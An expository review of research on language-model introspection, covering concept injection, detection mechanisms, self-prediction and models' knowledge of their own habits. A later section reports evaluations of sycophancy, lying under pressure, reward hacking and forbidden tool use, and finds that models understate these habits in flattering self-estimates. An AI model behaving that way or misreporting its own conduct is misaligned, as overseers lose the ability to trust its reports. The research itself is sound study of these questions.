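An explanation that is wrong about how a model reached its answer may still help people predict its other answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. The participants were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. They always saw the explanation second, so the small gain in accuracy may partly come from seeing the question again.

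Explanations helped more when language models made the predictions, raising accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. These models could decline to predict, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise found that explanations contained useful information about the later answers of every model it tested, and argues that some of this information comes from privileged access.

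But an explanation can help a reader predict a model's other answers simply because it states a fact or rule that the model will apply again. One of Hong and Roth's participants read that a school lunch programme served eligible students, and inferred that, according to the model, few students were guaranteed lunch. The participant had learned about the model's view of school lunches, but not how it had reached its first answer. Mistaken statements are useful in the same way. If a model writes that whales are fish, a reader can predict that it will also write that they are not mammals.

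The addition example shows that an explanation can predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. Someone who believed the model's account of carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it got right, although it had used another method. Only a problem on which the two methods gave different answers would expose the mistake. A test for privileged access should therefore also include an explanation of the same answer by another model with similar knowledge. If the model's own explanation led to better predictions, it would contain something that the other model lacked. That could still be a belief about whales or school lunches rather than knowledge of how the model had made its decision.

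## Can a model detect a change in its own internal state?

A model's explanation of its own behavior may predict its answers and still contain only what an outsider could have worked out from the text. Concept injection avoids this problem because the experimenter adds a pattern that is not in the text to the model's internal state. The experimenter knows what the pattern is and can check the model's report against it.

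### How concept injection works

To obtain the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for other words in the same prompt. This removes what the prompts have in common and leaves a pattern specific to bread:

v = a(bread) − a(average of other words)

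While the model answers a different question, the experimenter adds a multiple of this pattern to its activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three invented ones. If the activations are (4, 1, 2) for bread and (1, 1, 3) on average, the pattern is the difference, (3, 0, −1). At a strength of 2, the experimenter adds (6, 0, −2), so activations of (2, 5, 1) become (8, 5, −1).

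Experimenters tell the model in a prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues through the reply.

If the model immediately answers that it detects something, it cannot have learned this by rereading its output, because it has not yet written anything under the injection. The text before the answer is the same with and without an injection, so only the activations can explain a difference in the answers. Later parts of the reply are weaker evidence. In one trial, Claude began by denying that it detected anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about something else, and only then reported an injected thought. It could have inferred the injection from that odd word.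 Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept.

### Detection in Claude

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both reported the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. They raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so a false-alarm rate much above 3% is unlikely. Both models date from 2025, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about current models.

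The model usually did not report a concept that was injected too weakly, while very strong injections produced garbled text or replies dominated by the concept. Sometimes the concept affected the reply even though the model denied detecting it. When "ocean" was injected, for example, Claude denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean was calm.

Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't seem to have said "yes" only to get a chance to talk about the concept. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

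### Detecting an injection without naming it

A model that correctly names an injected concept hasn't necessarily detected the injection, because injecting the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" in answer to any question. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) therefore studied detection and naming separately. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, injecting each concept at several layers and strengths.

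| Result | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Lowest detection rate at any layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These rates exclude incoherent replies, which were common at some layers and strengths. There were also few trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate could be several per cent.

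Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, a model names the right concept only when the injection has made that word more likely, and otherwise gives a default guess. Even when the "apple" answers are excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

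They also argue that the wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concepts. However, their grading largely guaranteed this, because it counted any related word as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning". The low rate of correct naming is better evidence that the models lacked even a rough idea of the concept. If they had had one, near misses would have raised that rate well above 14%.

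Two further experiments changed naming more than detection. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word, Qwen's correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. In a third experiment, wrong names appeared about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The model seems to detect early on that something is unusual, and to name the right concept only if the continuing injection overcomes its default guess.

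### Claims to have hands

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test for this, experimenters have to run the injection while asking questions whose correct answer is "no", because trials without an injection cannot show the effect.

Lindsey tried this with unrelated factual questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald found little increase in their two models. Smaller models may differ, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections also made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" to questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

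Qwen sometimes affirmed strange claims when the questions were closer to the original. Lederman and Mahowald told it that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half the trials. In one setting, it reported feeling hands on 29% of trials with an injection. In the same setting, it said on 16.3% of trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate for injected thoughts at those layers, so a readiness to affirm strange claims could explain a large part of the detections, but not all of them.

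The models also judged, from a transcript that gave no evidence either way, whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model. At many layers, injecting a thought into the judging model made it say "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. The injection may bias the model towards "yes", or the model may detect a disturbance in itself and attribute it to the other model.

At some layers, the models answered "yes" much more often when the question was about themselves than when it was about another model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states, but later lost confidence in that reading. The question about another model used a longer prompt, and an equally long prompt about the model itself also lowered the "yes" rate. With a short prompt, the gap in "yes" rates between the two questions shrank but often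 remained.

Singh and colleagues compared injecting a concept into a model's activations with telling the model in a prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reported injected thoughts in both cases, although the prompt had changed nothing inside the network directly. "Injection" was a reasonable answer to the prompt at first, because the only other option was that nothing had happened. But when Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as an option, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. Their reports seem to reflect a general irregularity rather than interventions on their activations.

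### Is this how people introspect?

Lederman and Mahowald compare their models to people as Nisbett and Wilson described them. They suggest that the models, like people, receive a real but uninformative signal and then invent an account of its content.

The comparison works best for the invented account. Nisbett and Wilson held that people guess as an outsider would. If models do the same, a model with an injected thought should give the same wrong names as a model that has to guess without one. Lindsey's results hint at this. One version of Claude Opus 4, trained to avoid refusals, sometimes reported thoughts when none had been injected, and its most common answers were "apple" and "elephant". A direct test would be to start an uninjected Qwen's reply with "Yes, the thought is about" and count how often it continued with "apple".

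The comparison is weaker for detection. The shoppers in the stockings experiment did not first notice something unusual and then misidentify it, so Nisbett and Wilson's theory didn't predict that models would detect a disturbance, although it is compatible with that result. Default guesses also aren't distinctively human, since any system that must name something it cannot identify will produce one. The answer "apple" also differs from the shoppers' talk of quality, which was a theory about causes.

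### Evidence that models detect the content

The strongest evidence against a content-agnostic account comes from a model that also processes images. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, showed Gemma-3-27B a plain grey image and injected one of 150 concepts as it replied. The model had to report what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was. It reported an injection on 44.7% of trials and gave the exact word on 31.3%, with three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

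They then kept the injection the same but asked for the first word that came to mind, and the model gave the concept only 3.3% of the time. If injection only made the word more likely, the two questions should have produced similar rates. However, the baseline may be sensitive to wording. Without any injection, Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model gave "apple" a probability of 97% when told to name a word, but 2.1% when asked for the first word that came to mind. A better baseline would ask something closer to the original question, such as what another model is thinking about.

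Gemma was also the only model of the six tested that clearly named concepts more often than this baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of injections but correctly named only 3.3%, which is the pattern Lederman and Mahowald describe. Content-agnostic detection may therefore be specific to certain models.

Even Gemma had trouble with what psychologists call reality monitoring, the ability to distinguish what one perceives from what one imagines. When the image showed an unrelated object, its detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and it almost never named the injected concept correctly. Stronger injections often made it report seeing the concept. The Claude models in Lindsey's study did better on a similar test with text, where they could copy a sentence and also name a concept injected while they read it.

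In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a different test of whether a model can identify an injected concept. They injected the concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier exchange, then stopped the injection before asking the model to identify it. The model answered with a digit from a numbered list of nine concepts, and the order of the list changed between trials. A general tendency to write "death" or "music" therefore could not help it choose correctly.

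The researchers read the model's preferences from activations near the end of the network instead of relying on its final answer. With the best prompt, the activations contained 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17, which is equivalent to narrowing nine options down to about three. The activations identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

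Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection's effects may persist without the model recognising them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The information about the concept was greatest under a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance. The experiment shows that the model can still use the content to choose from a list, but it does not show that the model uses it to detect an injection.

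### Detection that fades before the answer

By default, the same Qwen model almost always denied that a concept had been injected. Its probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for a signal in the layers before the output with the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-word probabilities as if that layer were the last. They injected the concepts at layers 21 to 42 of 64. A difference between injected and normal trials appeared at about layer 48, peaked between layers 58 and 62, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

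Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern on trials where their models denied that an injection had occurred. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again towards the final layers. Injections had no such effect when the models were asked factual questions.

This resembles covert detection in experiments where people notice a swapped choice and say nothing. But those people could later say what they had noticed, whereas researchers inferred the model's detection from its activations. A raised probability of "yes" in a middle layer might also be an intermediate step that later layers correctly revise.

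Changing the prompt provides evidence that the model can use the signal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. If these probabilities are treated as hit and false-alarm rates, sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.1 to about 2.2. The added text therefore made the model better at distinguishing the two cases, not just more likely to say "yes".

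It's less clear why the document worked. When a model was asked only whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text helped more than the document did. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The model could also answer the salience question from the concept's ordinary effect on its activations, without detecting an intervention.

### How the detection works

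*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected at layer 37 of 62. The paper looks at features, which are recurring patterns of activity in parts of the network. Some features in later layers, called gates, push the model to answer "no" by default. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond to particular kinds of disturbance. Together, the evidence carriers turn the gates down, which allows the model to answer "yes".

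Interventions support this account. Resetting the leading gates to their normal activity during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injected trials into normal ones made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism, but not all of it.

The experiments are also evidence against a simple bias towards "yes". If detection depended on a single "yes" direction in the activations, reversing a pattern that caused a "yes" should cause a "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

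The mechanism suggests that "content-agnostic" combines two claims: that detection doesn't depend on which concept is injected, and that a model can detect a concept without being able to name it. Detection does depend on the concept. Some evidence carriers respond to specific subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and the model detected "trees" 97% of the time but "monuments" never. But a model can be more sensitive to some concepts than others without being able to name them. Macar and colleagues found that naming relies mostly on separate, later parts of the network.

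The ability to tell injected trials from normal ones appears during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Before this stage, the open model OLMo-3.1-32B often reported injections that had not happened. Afterward, its false alarms fell close to zero, and it still detected some real injections. Training it only to imitate the better replies did not have this effect. Preference training may therefore have produced both the ability and the tendency to answer "no" by default, which hides that ability.

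Macar and colleagues believe that models can detect changes in their internal states better than they show. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. But the model may only have become more willing to report a change, not better at detecting one. If the true false-alarm rate was originally 0.1%, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8 both before and after the removal.

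### Training models to report

Training can improve detection much further. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the models raised false alarms. The gains in detection varied, with Llama 3 8B reaching only 43.3%.

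The trained models had learned to detect a particular kind of pattern. Rivera and Africa used other methods to make new patterns of the same overall size. Gemma 2 9B detected most of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training patterns and almost none of the others. A developer could not rely on such a model to report unfamiliar kinds of tampering.

Detection also did not help the models resist the injected patterns. Rivera and Africa injected patterns that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, and all five models they tested gave those answers more often after the training than before. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Strong injections had often made the untrained models incoherent, whereas the trained ones remained fluent and gave the wrong answer. The trained models thus monitored the injections without controlling their effects. The training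 also reduced Gemma's score on a school mathematics test from 82.8% to 13.0%.

Macar and colleagues made a much smaller change, training a single set of numbers that was always added to Gemma's activations at one layer, without altering the rest of the model. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. Because the addition is so small, it probably relies on processing that the model already has.

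All these experiments tested states that researchers imposed. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, also studied ordinary states. They trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron (one of the network's basic units) at a given word. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when they replaced the neuron's value while the model ran, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers.

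In causal bypass, a model reports on its internal state by using the input text instead of the state itself. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the text contains a number. A model could learn to report high activation from the number in the text, without using the neuron. Its reports would be accurate until somebody changed the neuron's activation without changing the text.

To prevent this, Tang and colleagues also replaced the neuron's value at random during training and rewarded the model for reporting the new value. The reports then followed the altered values much better and remained accurate for natural ones. They were also more reliable on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. However, the ability did not transfer to neurons or layers left out of the training, so a model trained this way can report only the states its developers included.

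Tang and colleagues require a model's report to follow both natural and altered values of its internal state. Concept injection tests only altered values, and a model could pass by detecting anomalies. Even if a model reliably detected injected concepts, this would not show whether it can report the states that arise when it answers an ordinary question.

### Learning to change a hidden state

In human neurofeedback, people learn to change their brain activity using a signal that reflects it. In one version, they try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing which pattern of activity controls its size. Li Ji-An and colleagues earlier reported that language models could control their activations in a similar procedure. But the models could work out from examples what the researchers were measuring, such as whether a sentence was morally good, and then succeed by writing or planning a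 kind sentence.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed that route. They told four open models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without explaining that a probe calculated the score from their activations. In one condition, the score rewarded activations that the probe read as positive. In another, it rewarded those read as negative, and in a third it was random. If a model could use the feedback, its activations should have moved in opposite directions in the first two conditions.

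Of 120 comparisons between those two conditions, 45 showed a reliable difference in the expected direction, but all the effects were small and most came from one dataset and one model. In one set of results, the probe's reading became more positive over the turns whatever the score rewarded, even when the score was random. Repeating a sentence in a long conversation apparently changes the activations by itself, so the conditions need to be compared with each other.

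The Claude models in Lindsey's study did change their activations when told to think about aquariums while copying a sentence. That instruction named the target, whereas Aoki and colleagues' models had to discover it from a score. People in neurofeedback studies can sometimes discover a target this way, but their brain activity can also vary more, because looking at the same picture doesn't fix it. The text in a transformer's context determines its activations, so while the sentence stays the same, they can change only as earlier turns and scores accumulate in that context.

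## Does a model know its own habits better than an outsider does?

A model that detects an injected concept is reporting on a single moment. Developers also want to know how a model usually behaves, such as how often it gives up a correct answer when a user objects. Asking the model takes much less work than testing it, but the answer is useful only if it is accurate. Psychologists have asked people similar questions about their self-control and compared the answers with how those people behaved in the laboratory.

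### What people know about their self-control

The Self-Control Scale is a questionnaire with statements such as "I am good at resisting temptation". *Reported Self-control is not Meaningfully Associated with Inhibition-related Executive Function* (Saunders, Milyavskaya and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people with higher scores are better at ignoring the word in the Stroop task or the neighbouring items in the flanker task. Across five data sets with 2,641 people in total, the evidence favoured no relationship. People with higher scores showed slightly less interference, but the correlations were only about −0.03 for response times and −0.06 for errors.

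One possible reason is that these tasks are unreliable measures of how people differ. Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, point out that such tasks became popular because they produce the same effect in nearly everyone, which leaves little variation between people:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

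Low reliability reduces the correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Unreliable measures make a correlation look weaker than it is. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9 and the task 0.4 (both numbers are invented), a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.24. But unreliability explains little of the weak correlation between questionnaires and tasks. When Saunders and colleagues corrected for it, the correlations rose only to between 0.05 and 0.08 in size.

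The questionnaire and the tasks probably measure different things. Dang and colleagues note that people describe their usual behaviour in questionnaires but are asked to do their best in tasks. The questionnaire may not mainly measure resistance to impulses either. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) analysed 32,049 observations of 559 people in daily life and found that those high in self-control had fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, which would leave them fewer impulses to resist. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, self-reports correlated at 0.19 with a task that included temptations, but not reliably with conventional tasks. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that people don't know their own habits.

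Other studies compare how people judge themselves with how their friends judge them. Simine Vazire found in 2010 that people were better than their friends at judging their own anxiety, which is hard for others to see. Friends were better at judging intelligence, where people's wish to think well of themselves biases their view.

If models resemble people, they should describe their own behaviour inaccurately, and too favourably when it is undesirable. Their descriptions should also be largely generic if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain themselves using shared theories. That last prediction would be wrong if a model's answers fit its own behaviour much better than they fit other models' behaviour. A model that imitates its training text should also give generic answers, because that text describes AI assistants in general and was mostly written before the finished model had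 done anything.

### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about whether a model has to know more about itself than an outsider does to count as introspecting. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition that doesn't require this. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They reject a self-report from Google's Gemini that described reading its poem about elephants aloud several times. The model could not have done so, and they think the report imitated the way human writers describe their work.

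Comșa and Shanahan accept another example, in which a model writes a sentence and then judges from it whether its sampling temperature is high or low. Temperature controls how randomly the program draws each token. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature, so a higher setting gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Kumaran and colleagues used the same division to make Gemma's probabilities less extreme. The model's judgment can be right because the temperature affected the sentence, and Comșa and Shanahan consider that causal link enough.

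Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient who correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer that someone else used on them. The fever caused the report, but anyone could have read the thermometer. They therefore also require privileged access, meaning that the process must give more reliable information about the internal state than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

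They then tested four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the temperature was. In a second experiment, other models judged the same sentences. The models that had written the sentences were no more accurate than the others, and none did better than chance.

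The result undermines the example more than it undermines the lightweight definition, because that definition also requires a report to be accurate. An experiment to separate the two definitions would need accurate reports that an outsider could match. A model is also unlikely to have privileged access to its temperature, because the program applies temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network's only evidence of it is the text already written. Still, the stricter definition is the relevant one for a developer deciding whom to ask about a model's habits, because there is no special reason to ask the model if an outsider's answer is just as accurate.

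### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Inward* that, after fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of example), models could predict their own responses better than another model could. They asked questions such as what the second character of a model's response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

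The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on kinds of prompt that the training had not included.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
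| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the difference was not due to one model being more capable. More training examples did not close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it what had changed. Where the old and new behaviour differed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

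Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally working out "Fuji" and then taking its second letter. This would explain why they could not predict properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would be swayed by hints or by follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?", a habit that developers care about. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

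Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model might predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. One was the difference in the probabilities it gave them:

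direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

One study compared the probabilities a model assigned to sentences with its answers when asked which sentence was better. If models introspect, a model's answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage after accounting for the similarity between models. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, although the models usually chose the grammatical sentence. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result, even with nonsense text that had no correct answer.

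The two studies are compatible. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not fine-tune their models to report on themselves, and Binder's models were also poor at predicting themselves before fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that the advantage after fine-tuning would hold against a near-twin. But if a near-twin predicted the model equally well, that would not rule out self-simulation, because the near-twin could simulate the model almost as well as the model simulates itself.

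Whether self-simulation gives privileged access is also debatable. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one could find out what a model would answer by running it on the prompt. If a third party is allowed to do that, the model's prediction of its own answer fails the test that Song, Lederman and colleagues propose, although they cite the result as evidence of privileged access. A habit takes more work to check because measuring it requires many runs, so self-knowledge would save more work there than in predicting a single answer.

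### Predicting habits

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested knowledge of habits on nine behavioural evaluations, including demographic bias, sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's rules at a customer's request. They used six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the larger models both with and without reasoning, which made 12 model entries in total.

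Each evaluation measured how often a model did something in different situations. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed, across school and university subjects. The model estimated its rate for each subject, and the researchers correlated these estimates with the measured rates. A high correlation would mean that the model could predict in which subjects it was most likely to give in.

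They asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and used other models' answers about themselves to predict the first model's behaviour. The table shows the average correlations with that behaviour.

| Information in the question | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
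| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact items helped about as much when the question was about AI agents in general as when it was about the model itself. The difference was not reliable, and any benefit of asking about the model itself was probably no larger than 0.03. The other models' average of 0.35 exaggerates how much better an outsider does, because averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors.

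A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. Self-advantage is how much better a model's answers fit its own behaviour than other models' behaviour:

self-advantage = correlation with its own behaviour − average correlation with other models' behaviour

With the exact items, the difference was only 0.02 (0.27 − 0.25). Even that may not reflect self-knowledge, since a similar difference appeared when the question was about AI agents in general.

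A low self-advantage means little if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on factual questions, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects. It was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, so there was plenty for a model to know about itself. But that evaluation involved long conversations, and the model had only the opening state when it made its prediction. A poor prediction could therefore reflect the difficulty of forecasting a conversation. The evaluation also had only seven situations to compare.

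The demographic-bias evaluation is a better test, because models differed considerably and the question contained everything relevant. Asking a model about itself and asking about AI agents in general both gave a correlation of 0.26. However, across all the evaluations, models' answers about themselves added a little information to what other models' behaviour already predicted, mainly on bias and sycophancy. That information could come from reading the items well, which an outsider could also do.

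The larger models' self-descriptions were not reliably more accurate than the smaller models', but the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement, and stronger models have since appeared.

### The flattering shift

In the six evaluations where a high rate was undesirable, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On factual questions, where a high rate is desirable, models gave themselves slightly higher estimates than they gave AI agents in general.

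This fits the prediction from research on people, but a lower estimate isn't always less accurate. In an evaluation of reward hacking, where models could choose a wrong answer for a higher score, their estimates for themselves were on average only 2 points too low, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Models understated their own behaviour in other tests, most of all in one of whether they would use a forbidden tool under pressure. They denied that they would ever use it, and their estimates were on average 42 points too low.

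The shift may also come from how models interpret the question. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about a typical AI agent. Models seem to answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", but answer a question about AI agents in general with an estimate of frequency. Training that rewards models for refusing harmful requests could produce the same denial even if models had no tendency to think well of themselves.

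### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. In one version, the models learned to estimate how often they would answer "yes" to a particular kind of question. Afterwards they were much better at predicting a related habit, their tendency to endorse a behaviour more often when endorsing it meant answering "yes". This improvement extended to kinds of question left out of the training, but there was no broad improvement on the original evaluations.

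Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a fine-tuned model may partly describe how it behaved before the fine-tuning. Their figures support this clearly for only one of the four models, Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions correlated 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. The other three predicted their new behaviour at least as well as their old.

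Another version of the experiment used Binder's kind of training. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its habits rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern. Predicting a single response and knowing one's habits therefore seem to be separate abilities, which explains how Binder's positive result and this negative one can both be right.

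Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its next answer as it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that answer, but a rate across many situations is not present in any one computation. They have not tested this explanation. It also has to account for the models trained by Plunkett and colleagues, which could state preferences learned from thousands of separate choices. Those preferences may have been easier to report because each one affected every choice.

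### Is the cause the same in people and models?

The correlation of 0.04 between models' descriptions and their behaviour measures something different from the near-zero correlations in people, though the numbers are similar. Saunders and colleagues compared people with one another, so generic knowledge could not have helped, because people who all gave the same generic answer would have had the same score. Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within each model, where knowing which situations tend to bring out the behaviour in AI assistants in general is enough to produce a positive correlation. A closer copy of the human study would ask many models for one overall rate each. Twelve entries, some of them the same model with different settings, are too few for that.

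The explanations for the human result don't transfer well either. In people, questionnaires and tasks seem to measure different kinds of self-control, whereas the researchers showed the models the same items they had measured them on. Unreliable measurement is not the main cause, because Blandfort and Pawar excluded behaviour that was too noisy to predict and found that models gave consistent estimates when asked again.

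In the human study most like Blandfort and Pawar's, Morris and colleagues found that people described their own choices better than observers who had seen those choices. Blandfort and Pawar did not find this advantage in models. They gave models their own measured rates in some situations and asked them to predict the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the same rates from the same records, reached 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 might be better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's. The models predicted no better from their own record than from another model's.

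A shared cause is most plausible for the generic content of the answers. People may describe themselves using common beliefs about people, and models may do the same with common beliefs about AI assistants. Learning from text is enough to explain this in models. Where models' descriptions varied at all, they agreed with one another far more than with the models' own behaviour. On demographic bias, descriptions from different models correlated at 0.74 on average, while a model's description correlated with its own behaviour at only 0.35. People can also draw on memories of what they have done, but a model starting a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier ones.

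## Where does the comparison with people mislead alignment researchers?

People and models may both describe themselves in generic terms, but the causes may differ. It is risky for researchers to rely on the resemblance instead of a measurement, for instance when deciding why a model gave a false report or predicting how it will behave late in a long conversation. The inferences below are tempting because each is at least partly true of people, or once seemed to be.

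### Sharing an effect without sharing its cause

People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the essay's position, mainly when they believe they chose to write it. The usual explanations involve a sense of self. People have to reconcile the essay with what they think, unless they can explain it by saying they were ordered to write it.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. The essays shifted its ratings despite an instruction not to base them on the earlier task. In a second study of 900 conversations, the gap between ratings after favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 standard deviations when the researchers demanded a particular essay, and 2.32 when they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. They concluded that the model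 has "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood".

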